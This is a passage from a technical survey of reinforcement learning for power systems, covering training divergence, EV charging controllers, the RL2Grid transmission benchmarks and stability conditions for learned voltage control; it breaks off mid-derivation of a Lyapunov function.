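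*Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning* (Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel, 2005) proves that fitted Q-iteration with trees converges if the trees' regions stay the same from one pass to the next. Extra-Trees don't guarantee this, because they choose their splits partly from the target values, which change with every pass. But a tree predicts an average of its training targets, so its predictions can't exceed the largest target. If rewards are bounded and the discount factor is below 1, the estimates therefore can't grow without limit, though they may not settle.

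### Target networks, and how often deep learners diverge

The usual remedy is a *target network*, a frozen copy of the value network that supplies the targets and that the algorithm refreshes only occasionally. In the two-state example, freezing the copy for 50 updates fixes the target at 1.98 times the weight's starting value, so the weight grows 1.97-fold over those updates instead of 107-fold. The weight nearly doubles again after each refresh and reaches 107 times its starting value after about seven refreshes. The target network slows the divergence but does not stop it, as van Hasselt and colleagues also point out.

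"Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad" tested how often value estimates diverge in practice by training variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, with 336 combinations of settings and three runs of each. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and the discount factor was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in magnitude, and the paper called any estimate beyond that *soft divergence*.

No run diverged without limit, but soft divergence occurred in 61 percent of the runs with plain Q-learning. Estimates often passed a million and then came back down. The variants with a target network were the most stable. Waiting longer before bootstrapping also helped. Plain Q-learning showed soft divergence in 94 percent of runs when it used one observed reward before switching to an estimate, and in 21 percent when it used ten. Larger networks were less stable under plain Q-learning. The researchers had expected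 the opposite because they thought larger networks would behave more like tables.

Runs with impossible values also tended to play badly, but some learners overestimated everything by a similar amount and still ranked the actions correctly. A charging controller could do the same, so a wrong value function doesn't prove that the controller is bad. Impossible values are still a useful warning because they are easy to check for. At the 20-port site in the first section, every reward is zero or negative, so any clearly positive value estimate must be an error.

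How long to freeze the copy is still an open research problem. Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*, found that learning sometimes failed entirely with short freezes, was fast but then stalled with medium ones, and was slow but succeeded with long ones. They prove that the freeze should lengthen geometrically during training, by about 0.7 percent per refresh with a discount factor of 0.99. The proof covers only Q-learning with values stored in a table, but in a small test on a simulated moon landing, a neural network also trained more steadily with lengthening freezes.

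*Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes the theory of Q-learning with function approximation as still incomplete. It cites a provably stable variant that combines a target network with a cap on the estimates. That variant uses linear function approximation, so the guarantee doesn't extend to the neural networks in most charging studies.

### Overestimated values

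Overestimation arises even when training does not diverge. Suppose five power levels are all worth exactly 10, and each estimate is independently 2 too high or 2 too low with equal chance. The highest estimate is 12 in 31 cases out of 32. If a learner uses the highest estimate as its target, the target is therefore almost 1.9 too high on average, and bootstrapping spreads this error to the estimates for earlier states. If the learner instead estimates costs and uses the lowest estimate, as in the 100-car study, the same effect makes the costs look too low.

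Actor-critic methods have the same problem, because the actor also moves towards commands that the critic rates highly by mistake.

TD3 uses the lower estimate from its *twin critics*, so it overrates a command only if both critics do. This makes its estimates somewhat pessimistic. If each critic is independently off by 2 as above, the lower of the two estimates averages 9 for an action worth 10. The critics aren't fully independent, though, because they learn from the same stored data and targets. If the buffer contains no cold evening with a full car park, both may overrate full-power charging on such an evening.

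### Data that move with the policy

In ordinary supervised learning, the training data stay the same while the model learns. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead describes a loop in which the policy determines the data, the data determine the targets used to update the network, and each update changes the policy.

Suppose a charging controller learns that electricity is cheap after midnight and starts to postpone charging. It then mostly encounters evenings with many half-empty cars and gets less and less data on early charging. If early charging would have been better, the controller may not learn this. In this way, two runs that differ only in their first few hundred random choices can end up with different charging policies.

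PPO limits how quickly the data can shift by clipping its policy updates. Let $\rho$ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and $A$ the *advantage*, meaning how much better the action turned out than expected. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where the clip function keeps $\rho$ between the two limits, and $\epsilon$ is often 0.2. If the old policy charged at full power with probability 0.30 and that worked well, the objective offers no further gain once the probability reaches 0.36. This removes the incentive for a large change but doesn't forbid one. An update that helps in one situation can still shift the policy in others through the shared weights, and many small steps in a bad direction still add up.

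SAC's bonus for randomness, called an *entropy term*, counters early commitment by keeping the agent's data varied. If the bonus is too large, the controller keeps charging at random when it should follow the best plan, and if it is too small, it no longer prevents early commitment. The deadly triad is still present in SAC because it uses a replay buffer and bootstrapped critics.

When several agents learn at once, the training data keeps changing even if each agent learns slowly. Suppose two chargers have separate learners and share a transformer that can supply only one of them at full power. Both learn to charge at two o'clock, the cheapest hour, and receive an overload penalty. Both then switch to three o'clock and overload the transformer again. Each learner treats the other as part of its environment, so that environment changes whenever the other learns. A common remedy is to train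 with a critic that receives every charger's action. This makes the learning targets more stable, but the critic's inputs grow with the fleet, which brings back the problem of scale from the previous section. The 100-car study has a single decision-maker, so this cause does not affect its results.

Constrained training adds one more moving part, because the Lagrange multipliers change along with the policy and can oscillate.

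### Networks that stop learning

Since 2025, research on unstable training has paid growing attention to the networks themselves. In *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) studied the *gradient*, which determines how each weight changes. They first trained image classifiers, shuffling the labels from time to time to imitate the moving targets of RL. Shallow networks partly recovered after a shuffle, but deep ones collapsed and their gradients shrank. Deep RL agents showed the same pattern on Atari games.

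Their remedy adds connections that carry information from the early layers directly to all the later ones, and uses a different optimiser that accounts for how the error surface curves. With both changes, a value-based learner improved on 90 percent of the 57 games, by a median of 83 percent. PPO improved by a median of 31 percent. On two simulated control tasks, ordinary PPO collapsed as the network grew, despite its clipping, but the modified version stayed stable.

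This may matter less for charging than those figures suggest, because the networks in the Ghent study and at the 20-port site are both small. The results are more relevant to anyone planning to handle a bigger fleet with a deeper network.

Small networks can also suffer *loss of plasticity*, becoming worse at learning new things, often because they have fitted their early data too closely. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) presents a theory in which the gradient shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/k$ after $k$ learning iterations, and proposes reweighting individual samples to keep it large enough.

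Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, studied the effect of noisy data, which a charging site would also produce. They trained SAC on three simulated walking and running tasks and added random errors to the measurements or the commands. To measure plasticity, they gave the critic a small new fitting task and recorded the share of the error it removed in a fixed number of steps.

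On the harder tasks, noise made the loss of plasticity worse, mostly early in training, but on the easiest task it reduced the loss. Resetting all the networks every 200,000 steps helped most under measurement noise, and its advantage grew with the noise level. *Layer normalisation*, which keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range, mainly prevented runaway values. Under measurement noise, combining it with resets did worse than resets alone, and the reason isn't clear.

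In the hardest case, a four-legged runner with the noisiest measurements, plain SAC's value estimates diverged and training never recovered. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that keeping value estimates stable matters more than preventing the gradual loss of plasticity. The deadly triad is therefore still a problem in 2026 for SAC, one of the standard algorithms for charging. The newer methods fail less often in games and simulated robots, but none comes with a proof that a neural-network controller will converge, and neither of the two experimental studies tested a charging site.

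### Training with known grid physics

Training a charging controller has an advantage over training an Atari player, because engineers already know many of the physical relations involved. For example, charging at 10 kW for a quarter of an hour adds 2.5 kWh to a battery, before losses, and power-flow equations give the voltages that result from a set of loads. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm has to learn these relations from rewards.

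Orfanoudakis and colleagues built them into the training of the voltage-aware TD3 controller that the first section introduced. Their method, PI-TD3, works as follows:

1. Take a stretch of $K$ consecutive steps from the replay buffer, and keep the things that charging can't influence, such as household loads, prices and arrivals.
2. Let the current policy choose new charging commands for those steps, and compute the resulting battery levels, voltages and rewards from the equations.
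3. Calculate how a small change in each policy weight would change the sum of those rewards, plus the critic's estimate of everything after step $K$.
4. Adjust the policy in the direction that raises the total.

In ordinary TD3, the actor learns only from the critic's estimates of how good its commands are. PI-TD3 replaces those estimates with calculated consequences for the first $K$ steps, which cover five hours when $K = 20$ and each step is 15 minutes. The critics still learn by one-step bootstrapping from stored data, so the method makes the actor less dependent on them but does not remove the deadly triad.

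On a simulated network with 150 chargers, PI-TD3 reached a stable policy about four times faster than TD3, and its five training runs differed considerably less. Looking ahead five steps was clearly worse than ten or twenty, while forty added almost nothing. Over 50 test scenarios on a deliberately overloaded grid, cars left with 95.6 percent of their target charge under PI-TD3's final policy, compared with 90.2 percent under TD3's. PI-TD3 averaged 104 voltage violations per scenario, compared with 128 for TD3 and 107 with no charging at all. It did slightly better than no charging because it fed power back to the grid at useful times.

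The paper's text also reports 19 percent lower costs for PI-TD3 than for TD3, but its results table shows higher costs for PI-TD3, €2,025 against €1,900. However, PI-TD3 put more energy into the cars, and its cost per kWh left in the batteries was about 7 percent lower.

In the same test, SAC, a standard algorithm, charged 20.3 MWh but discharged 18.9 MWh. Cars left with 58 percent of their target, barely above the 52 percent they would have had without charging. The researchers used default settings for the standard algorithms, so tuning might have helped.

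The method needs a correct model of the power network. If the real cables differ from the ones in the equations, the calculated consequences will be wrong in the same way on every run, so repeated training won't reveal the error.

### Why one good run is weak evidence

The comparison of PI-TD3 with the other algorithms uses the best trained model for each algorithm. The reported spread is the variation between test scenarios, so an operator can't use it to predict how good the next training run will be.

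Reporting only the best run can make a method look much better than it usually is. The four runs of the hospital controller left 14.7 percent of the energy undelivered on average, give or take 9.5 points. If such runs follow a bell curve, the best of four would typically leave only about 5 percent undelivered, about a third of the average.

A few good runs in a row are also weak evidence that training is reliable. If all five runs are acceptable, the true share of bad runs could still be as high as 45 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If all 20 are acceptable, it could still be as high as 14 percent.

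An operator needs only one good controller, so it could train 20 agents and install the best. This is reasonable if the operator tests the chosen agent on days that played no part in the choice. The 100-car study has only three test days, and its headline savings come from choosing the best performer on those same days. The ranking also changed between days, with trees doing better on the first and networks on the other two.

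The objection fails if the controller needs regular retraining. Gokhale and colleagues retrained every ten days to save computing time, but they say that in practice an operator should retrain every evening on the next day's forecast prices. The result could then vary from one evening to the next. If one retraining in 20 produced a poor controller, the fleet would have a poor controller on about 18 days a year. An operator could catch many of these by testing each new controller on a fixed set of simulated days, including some with heavy household load. If the controller did worse than a simple charging rule, the operator could use that rule instead.

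## Keeping a simulated transmission grid running for a month

A badly trained charging controller leaves cars undercharged or overloads a transformer, but one on a transmission grid, the high-voltage network that carries power from generators to towns, could black out a region. Researchers therefore develop transmission controllers in simulation, often with Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from the French transmission operator RTE. In 2019, RTE started a series of contests using this simulator, called "Learning to Run a Power Network".

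It is hard to tell from the contest scores which method is better, because each contest used different data and each team chose its own inputs and short list of permitted actions. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) turned the contest grids into a standard set of tasks. Researchers at MIT and RTE worked on it with staff of grid operators in Britain and Germany.

### A month in five-minute steps

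An episode covers about a month of operation, or roughly 8,000 steps of five minutes. At each step the controller receives the output of every generator, the demand at every load, and the flow on every line as a share of its limit. Some lines go out of service for maintenance on dates the controller knows in advance. In the harder tasks, a simulated opponent also disconnects lines without warning, as a storm might.

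A line that stays over its limit for more than two steps disconnects automatically. The power it carried then spreads over the remaining lines and can overload them too, causing a cascade. The episode ends in collapse when generation no longer meets demand or when part of the grid separates from the rest. The main score is *survival*, the average share of the month that passes before collapse.

The controller can relieve an overloaded line by changing what the generators produce. *Redispatch* does this with conventional power stations, and *curtailment* reduces wind or solar output. Both cost money, partly because the operator must compensate the owners. The controller can also change how the grid is wired, by disconnecting a line or rearranging the connections inside a substation. Switching is almost free because it takes only a remote command, though engineers disagree about how often they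 can operate the equipment without wearing it out.

### How many ways there are to rewire a substation

Each substation in the benchmark has two *busbars*, metal bars that join whatever connects to them. When everything is on one bar, the substation is a single junction. Moving some lines to the second bar splits it into two junctions, which changes the paths power can take and can relieve an overloaded line.

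The smallest grid in the benchmark is a standard test network with 14 substations, known as the 14-bus grid. One of its substations has four lines, two generators and one load. For a substation with $N_{\text{lines}}$ lines, $N_g$ generators and $N_l$ loads, Marchesini and colleagues give the number of rearrangements as

$$N = 2^{N_{\text{lines}}+N_g+N_l-1} - 2^{N_g+N_l} - 1,$$

which here is $2^6 - 2^3 - 1 = 55$.

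Each of the seven elements can go on either bar, which gives $2^7 = 128$ arrangements. Half are duplicates, because swapping the two bars changes nothing, so 64 remain. In eight of these, all four lines share a bar. One of the eight is the unsplit substation, and the other seven cut a generator or the load off from every line. Removing all eight leaves 56, so the formula's final subtraction of 1 looks like a mistake. *MARL2GRID-TR*, a follow-up benchmark by Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026), excludes only the unsplit arrangement, which gives 63.

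The difference hardly matters for large substations, because each extra connection doubles the count. With 17 connections there are $2^{16}$, or 65,536, arrangements before subtracting any. Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues (2023), in *Managing power grids through topology actions*, counted 66,918 rearrangements in a contest grid with 59 lines, and a single substation accounted for more than 97.9 percent of them. Choosing one rearrangement at each of three steps gives about $3 \times 10^{14}$ possible plans.

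Before any learning began, Marchesini and colleagues spent 72 hours simulating switching actions and ranked them by how long the grid kept running. The easiest version of each task keeps only the top 50. On the 36-bus grid, later levels allow 302, 1,829, 11,071 and finally all 66,978 actions. The paper leaves out results for the full lists because the runs needed so much computing and the learners did so badly.

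### Survival with and without operators' rules

The main comparison uses the 50-action version. Marchesini and colleagues trained DQN, PPO and SAC on four grids, alone and with each of two rules based on what human operators do. The *idle* rule does nothing while every line is below 95 percent of its capacity, and hands control to the learner when one exceeds that. The *recovery* rule also leaves emergencies to the learner, but uses quiet periods to return the substations to their original arrangement, one at a time.

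| Grid | PPO alone | PPO with idle rule | PPO with recovery rule | Best of all nine combinations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14-bus, maintenance only | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 36-bus, with opponent | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 118-bus, maintenance only | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 118-bus, with opponent and batteries | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

On the 14-bus grid, PPO alone kept the power on for about three weeks of the month on average, and with the idle rule it almost always reached the end. The rule helped DQN even more, raising the fraction of the month it survived from 0.07 to 0.86. On the larger grids, the best result was 0.29, or a little over eight days.

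Even a survival of 0.99 would be poor for a real grid. If collapses come halfway through the month on average, it means about one month in 50 ends in a blackout.

The idle rule probably helps because most steps need no action. Without the rule, a learner picks an action every five minutes, including thousands of times when the grid is fine and switching can only make things worse. Early in training, when its choices are close to random, it may cause a collapse before it has encountered many of the situations it needs to learn about.

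The learned responses to overloads must contribute a lot to survival, as well as the idle rule. Without a learner, the rule produces an agent that never acts, and in the follow-up benchmark such an agent survived for 0.18 of the month on the 14-bus grid. The two papers used different tests, but that is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.18 and 0.99.

Some of the other scores also look worse when compared with doing nothing. DQN alone scored 0.07 and seems to have done more harm than good, while SAC alone scored 0.17, about the same as doing nothing. *RL2Grid* gives no do-nothing score for the larger grids, so it is hard to say whether a survival of 0.19 reflects any useful learning.

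The discount factor is also oddly low for a month-long task. Marchesini and colleagues tried 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, and 0.9 worked best. At that value, a reward one hour ahead counts for 28 percent of its full value, and a reward three hours ahead for about 2 percent, so the learner has almost no reason to prepare in the morning for the evening peak. If the discount applies once per decision, the idle rule lengthens this horizon, because one decision can cover a long quiet period.

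The redispatch tasks have far fewer choices, since each generator has just one continuous setting, but the scores were no better. PPO did best on all four grids, with survival between 0.08 and 0.25.

### Two safety constraints, and why the constrained agents did worse

*RL2Grid* also states the tasks as constrained MDPs, with a choice of two constraints.

The collapse constraint adds a cost of 1 for any step with unmet demand and another 1 if part of the grid has separated, and the total must be zero. Since the episode ends at the first such event, a policy meets this constraint only if the grid never collapses, which the survival score already measures. The cost is also the same whether a policy fails on the first day or the last.

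At every step, the overload constraint adds 1 for each overloaded line and 1 for each line that is out because of an overload. The total over the episode must stay below a threshold, which appears to be 50. At that threshold, a single line that stays out for a little over four hours uses up the whole month's allowance. The paper's appendix reverses the thresholds, giving 0 for overloads and 50 for collapse. This is probably a labelling error, because an episode that stops at its first collapse can't reach a collapse total of 50. If it isn't an error, the collapse constraint had no effect in the experiments, and the overload constraint required a month without a single overload.

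Marchesini and colleagues trained a Lagrangian version of PPO, with its rising penalty for violations, under each constraint on the 14-bus grid. Neither agent learned to run the grid, and both overloaded lines more severely than the unconstrained agents, the opposite of what the constraints were for. The researchers hypothesise that the constrained problem was too hard to optimise for the agents to become competent at the task.

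This is plausible, since an agent that can't run the grid can't prevent overloads either. But the reward in the unconstrained tasks also includes a fixed penalty for each disconnected line, while the reward in the constrained tasks doesn't. The constrained agents may have done worse partly because they lacked this useful signal.

A direct test would start with the unconstrained PPO policy, which already keeps the grid running for most of the month, then add the overload constraint. If the hypothesis is right, overloads should fall, because the agent no longer has to learn the basic task under a rising penalty. If they rise again, the problem is the constraint or the way the penalty changes. Restoring the penalty for disconnected lines in a second run would distinguish between the two explanations.

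The follow-up benchmark provides some indirect evidence. Its constrained agents kept violations fairly low, avoiding the earlier excess, but they again failed to keep the grid running for long. Under the overload constraint, they kept it running for at most 0.04 of the month, or just over a day, compared with 0.18 for doing nothing.

Even the good constraint results may be misleading, because the constraint limits total overload across the episode, and an early blackout lowers that total by leaving less time for overloads. An agent could meet the limit by letting the grid collapse on the first day. Measuring overload per step survived would remove this loophole, as would penalizing a collapsed episode for every step it missed.

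### How contest agents combine search, rules and learning

The learners in *RL2Grid* are standard algorithms with at most one added rule. Contest teams built much more around theirs. Lehna and colleagues describe in detail the agent that came second in the main 2020 contest track, from a team called Binbinchen. It was built in four stages, each with its own name:

1. The *Teacher* runs the simulator until some line passes 92.5 percent of its capacity. It then tries all 66,918 switching actions in simulation, one step ahead, and takes the one that leaves the most heavily loaded line with the lowest loading. After many scenarios, the team keeps the 208 actions that it chose most often.
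2. The *Tutor* does the same search over only those 208 actions and records each situation with the action it took.
3. The *Junior*, a neural network, learns to imitate the Tutor from these records.
4. The *Senior* starts with the Junior's weights and improves them with PPO.

By the time reinforcement learning starts, search has already cut the action list by more than 99 percent and supplied a decent policy. Lehna and colleagues wanted to know how much reinforcement learning adds. They improved the Tutor with two more rules. One returns the grid to its original arrangement when loading is low. The other prioritizes actions that would keep the grid stable even if one more line failed, a condition called *N-1 security* that real operators have to maintain at all times.

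The two rules raised the Tutor's score by 27 percent compared with the original Binbinchen agent. With the same improvements, the learned Senior performed about as well as the Tutor. The benefit of learning was speed, because a trained network can choose an action without simulating all the candidates.

Shortening the list of actions can make it practical to simulate every one within a time step. If one simulation took 10 milliseconds, trying all 66,918 actions would take about 11 minutes, longer than the five-minute step. Trying 208 would take about two seconds. The case for learning therefore depends on how far someone can prune the list without losing actions that the grid will eventually need.

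The winner of a 2022 contest relied even more on search. It adapted AlphaZero, the game-playing method that looks several moves ahead and uses a neural network to judge the positions it reaches. According to Lehna and colleagues, the winning team replaced that network with a hand-written heuristic, which reduced training time. The agent used only switching, yet it matched others that could also change generator output. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) also applies an AlphaZero-inspired method to switching. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a review of the field, lists a recent system that combines large language models with a safety-oriented version of SAC.

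### Greedy search as a baseline

The Tutor is an example of *greedy search*. It picks the action that looks best one step ahead and ignores everything later. It needs no training, only a simulator and a forecast for the next five minutes, and with its two extra rules it matched the learned Senior. Most learned controllers in the contests don't use a model of the grid to plan ahead. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) says such methods are popular because they are easier to implement and tune.

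In principle a learned policy should beat greedy search, which will choose an arrangement that lowers the loading now even if it leaves the grid badly placed when a line goes out for maintenance in two hours. A learned policy can take the outage into account if it has seen enough such cases and its discount factor gives enough weight to later outcomes. The value of 0.9 in *RL2Grid* gives them little weight.

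A paper on learned switching should therefore report at least two baselines, an agent that does nothing and a greedy search over the same list of actions. *RL2Grid* reports neither. The newer *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) does better, comparing its method with plain PPO and an exhaustive one-step search. On the 118-bus grid, it also compares against an adaptation of the agent that won a 2023 contest. It reports the time each decision takes as well, where a learned policy has its clearest advantage.

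### Dividing the grid among several agents

The follow-up benchmark tries another way to cope with the number of actions, dividing the grid into zones, as real operators do, and giving each zone its own agent. The most successful learning method was MAPPO, a version of PPO in which a shared critic stabilises training but each agent then acts on its own. On two years of test data for the 14-bus grid, MAPPO kept the grid running for 79% of the month, compared with 38% for a single PPO agent that could observe the whole grid and 4% for QPLEX, a value-based method for several agents.

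The PPO result is about half the 0.74 from the first benchmark. The most likely reason is that the first benchmark gave PPO the 50 best actions, while the follow-up describes no such selection. The 0.74 also comes from the end of training rather than from a separate test set.

Here, survival fell to about 0.2 with the idle rule that had so helped a single agent, roughly the level of doing nothing. Marchesini and colleagues suggest in the follow-up that the agents need practice at coordinating their switching, and that the rule removes most of their chances to get it. Operators' rules therefore may not be a safe addition to every learner. The idle rule changes which situations the agents see during training, and the effect of that depends on how they learn.

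MAPPO failed at the switching task on the 118-bus grid. The follow-up attributes this to several problems that are mostly hidden on the small grid. Useful sequences of actions are very rare among tens of thousands of options. A change that relieves lines in one zone often overloads lines far away. The penalty arrives late and applies to every agent, so it is hard to trace to one agent's action. An early mistake can be impossible to undo because a line that has just disconnected cannot be reconnected right away.

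Redispatch went much better. On the 118-bus grid, a single PPO agent reached a survival of 0.67 and MAPPO 0.58, compared with 0.29 for doing nothing and 0.34 for a rule that only reconnects lines. The follow-up's episodes on this grid last one week instead of a month, so a survival of 0.67 is less than five days and isn't directly comparable with the 0.25 in *RL2Grid*.

### How far the results can be trusted

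Marchesini and colleagues stopped every *RL2Grid* training run after 48 hours. The versions with operators' rules run more slowly, so they completed considerably fewer steps, and their scores may understate what the rules can do. A limit like this can also change how methods rank. In the follow-up's redispatch task, PPO was behind MAPPO after 3 million steps but ahead after about 10 million. More computing probably wouldn't make the standard methods work on large grids, though, since the follow-up used about 120,000 CPU hours in total and its best switching method still failed there.

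The algorithms were standard, and the researchers tuned learning rates, batch sizes, reward weights and other settings before the main runs. They still describe the results of DQN and SAC on the 14-bus grid as lower than expected and plan to look for better settings. The low scores are therefore good evidence of what an engineer would get from standard algorithms with reasonable tuning, but weaker evidence of the best that reinforcement learning can do.

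Comparing results across papers is difficult even when the papers use the same simulator. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) tests on the 14-bus grid with 219 actions and three-week episodes. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) stops its episodes after 200 steps, which is less than 17 hours. An agent that survives all 200 steps has completed about 2.5% of a month-long episode.

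The simulated grids are also easier to run than real ones. They are smaller than real transmission systems, which can have thousands of buses. Their demand and generation data are synthetic, so they may lack the rare combinations of weather and failures that cause real blackouts. A random opponent tests only some of the possible line failures, whereas N-1 security requires checking every one. The simulator is harsher than reality in one respect, because it disconnects overloaded lines after a few steps, while real operators would do almost anything to prevent an overload from lasting that long.

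Grid2Op also calculates only the settled power flows at each five-minute step. It leaves out the fast changes in between, including the detailed behaviour of protection devices and of the inverters that connect solar panels and batteries. Keeping the simulated grid running is therefore no evidence of closed-loop stability on those shorter timescales, and a controller that completes every simulated month could still start an oscillation on a real grid within seconds of a switching action.

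## Learned voltage control: oscillation and the conditions that rule it out

Local networks traditionally correct their voltage with transformers that switch mechanically between settings. These transformers are too slow for the sudden changes that car charging and passing clouds cause. The inverters that connect solar panels, batteries and some cars to the grid are fast enough. They can raise or lower the voltage by supplying or absorbing *reactive power*, which flows back and forth within each AC cycle and delivers no net energy.

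Most local networks have no real-time communication, so each inverter has to act on its own voltage measurements. Cui, Li and Zhang (2021), in *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control*, trained a small neural network for each connection point, or *bus*, of a simulated 33-bus feeder, once with a limit on how steeply each controller could respond to a voltage deviation and once without. The voltages settled under the controllers trained with the limit, but swung widely back and forth under those trained without it, even though that training had converged.

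Training went fine, and the instability arose in the loop between the controllers and the grid. Runaway value estimates can't explain the swings, because the controllers were trained with REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm that learns from observed costs and has no value function.

### How a steep response makes the voltage oscillate

At each step, the controller at bus $i$ measures $v_i$, the deviation of its voltage from normal, and lowers its reactive power by $u_i(v_i)$. For the whole feeder this gives

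$$v(t+1) = v(t) - X\,u(v(t)),$$

where the matrix $X$ describes how much the voltage at each bus responds to reactive power at every other.

On a single bus with sensitivity $x$ and a straight-line response $u = kv$, each step multiplies the deviation by $1 - xk$. If $xk$ is below 1, the deviation shrinks smoothly. Between 1 and 2, the controller overshoots, but each swing is smaller than the last. Above 2, the swings grow. The rural line in the first section, which was 2.5 times as sensitive as the simulator, has $xk = 2.5$.

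On a feeder with several buses, the controllers also add to each other's corrections. Cui and colleagues give an example with three buses, one of which is the substation, so that $X$ covers the other two:

$$X = \begin{bmatrix} 0.20 & -0.16 \\ -0.16 & 0.97 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are about 1.00 and 0.17. Each belongs to a pattern of deviations across the two buses and acts as the sensitivity $x$ for that pattern. If both controllers have a slope of 3, the first pattern is multiplied by $1 - 3 \times 1.00 = -2$ at every step. A deviation of 1 percent grows to 2, 4 and then 8 percent, switching direction each time, so it passes the 5 percent limit at the third step. The second pattern roughly halves at every step, but almost any real disturbance contains some of the first.

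The negative entries in this matrix are odd, because $X$ has none on a feeder that branches like a tree, as Yeh, Yu and colleagues (2024) note in *Online Learning for Robust Voltage Control Under Uncertain Grid Topology*. Changing $-0.16$ to $0.16$ leaves the eigenvalues and all the limits below the same, but the dangerous pattern becomes one where both voltages are too high or both are too low, as they would be under heavy charging.

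A real inverter can only make corrections up to a limit, which stops the oscillation from growing but doesn't end it. Suppose a single bus has a sensitivity of 1 and a slope of 3, and the inverter can shift the voltage by at most 5 percentage points per step. A deviation of 1 percent becomes −2 percent, then 3 percent because the inverter hits its limit, and it keeps alternating between those two values. A more powerful inverter makes the swings larger. If it could shift the voltage by 20 points per step, the voltage would end up alternating between 12 percent above normal and 8 percent below.

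The training objective probably helps explain why training didn't prevent the oscillation. Training minimizes the sum of voltage deviations over a fixed number of steps, plus the control effort weighted by one hundredth. A bounded oscillation adds only a bounded amount to this total, and control effort adds little, so the objective does little to discourage steep responses that correct large deviations quickly.

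### The slope condition

For symmetric matrices, $A \prec B$ means that $B - A$ has only positive eigenvalues. Cui and colleagues prove that the feeder returns to normal after a small disturbance, with deviations shrinking exponentially, if every controller does nothing at zero deviation and has a slope that satisfies

$$0 < \frac{du_i}{dv_i} < k_i, \qquad \text{where } 0 \prec \mathrm{diag}(k) \prec 2X^{-1}.$$

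On a single bus, this is the same as requiring $xk$ to be below 2. The proof extends that to many buses:

1. Near normal voltage, each step multiplies the deviations by the matrix $I - XD$, where $D$ has the controllers' slopes on its diagonal. The deviations die away if all the eigenvalues of this matrix lie between −1 and 1.
2. $XD$ has the same eigenvalues as $D^{1/2} X D^{1/2}$, which is symmetric and therefore easier to bound.
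3. Since $D \prec 2X^{-1}$, these eigenvalues are all below 2. They are also above 0, because $X$ and $D$ have only positive eigenvalues.
4. Subtracting them from 1 gives numbers between −1 and 1.

The simplest way to satisfy the condition is to give every bus the same slope limit, 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of $X$. Cui and colleagues trace this rule to Zhu and Liu's *Fast Local Voltage Control under Limited Reactive Power* (2015). In the three-bus example, the limit is about 2.0, so a slope of 3 exceeds it.

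A uniform limit is wasteful here, because the first bus is much less sensitive than the second. For this matrix, the full condition works out to

$$(11.5 - k_1)(2.38 - k_2) > 3.61,$$

with both brackets positive. If $k_2$ is 2.0, $k_1$ can be no higher than about 2.0 either. Lowering $k_2$ to 1.5 lets $k_1$ rise to about 7.3. Cui and colleagues choose the limits that maximise a weighted sum of $\log k_i$. With equal weights, this maximises the product of the limits and gives training the largest box of slopes to search. In the example that box has limits of about 7.3 and 1.5, and it is nearly three times as large as the one with uniform limits.

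Conventional controllers have the same problem. *Real-Time Local Volt/VAR Control Under External Disturbances with High PV Penetration* (2017) warns that inverters near the end of long rural lines need gentler slopes, and that using the same slope everywhere makes a network prone to instability. In *Improved Voltage Regulation with Optimal Design of Decentralized Volt-VAr Control* (2025), simulated inverters with carefully chosen straight-line responses kept the voltages stable. Raising the slopes by 10 percent made the voltages oscillate until they exceeded the grid's physical limits.

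Learned controllers are therefore prone to the same kind of instability as conventional ones, but it can be harder to find. An engineer can read the slope of a straight-line controller from its settings, whereas a neural network's slope may be shallow at most voltages and far too steep in a narrow range that nobody tested.

### Building the limit into the network

Cui and colleagues solve this by choosing a network whose slopes are easy to read. For voltages above normal, its response has the form

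$$u(v) = \sum_j s_j \max(0,\, v - c_j), \qquad 0 = c_1 \le c_2 \le \dots$$

Each term is zero until the deviation passes its threshold $c_j$ and then adds its weight $s_j$ to the slope. With thresholds at 0, 2 and 4 percent and weights of 0.5, 0.9 and −0.4, the slope is 0.5 for deviations up to 2 percent, 1.4 between 2 and 4 percent, and 1.0 above 4 percent. The slope is always a running total of the weights, so it is enough to keep every running total between 0 and $k_i$. A mirror-image set of terms covers voltages below normal.

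Here every controller that training can produce satisfies the slope condition, even if the run went badly. By contrast, a Lagrange multiplier only penalizes violations during training.

In tests with random starting deviations, the best linear controller had an average cost of 0.44. The neural network's average cost was 0.38 with the uniform slope limit and 0.36 with the optimised limits, the latter 18 percent lower than the linear controller's. Most of the improvement seems to come from allowing a nonlinear response, and the optimised limits add a little more. The comparison excludes the unconstrained network, so it doesn't show how much that network's oscillations raise the average cost.

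Limiting each slope separately is stricter than necessary if the buses can communicate. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025) replaces the separate limits with a single requirement that the controllers' combined response increase with the voltages. This widens the set of controllers that training can produce, but it makes control depend on the communication links.

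### Lyapunov functions

A more general way to prove stability is to find a *Lyapunov function*, a measure of the distance from normal operation that falls at every step until the system returns to it. It is somewhat like the energy of a pendulum with friction, which decreases until the pendulum hangs still.

For the voltage problem, $V(v) = v^\top X^{-1} v$ works. Substituting the equation for the next step gives

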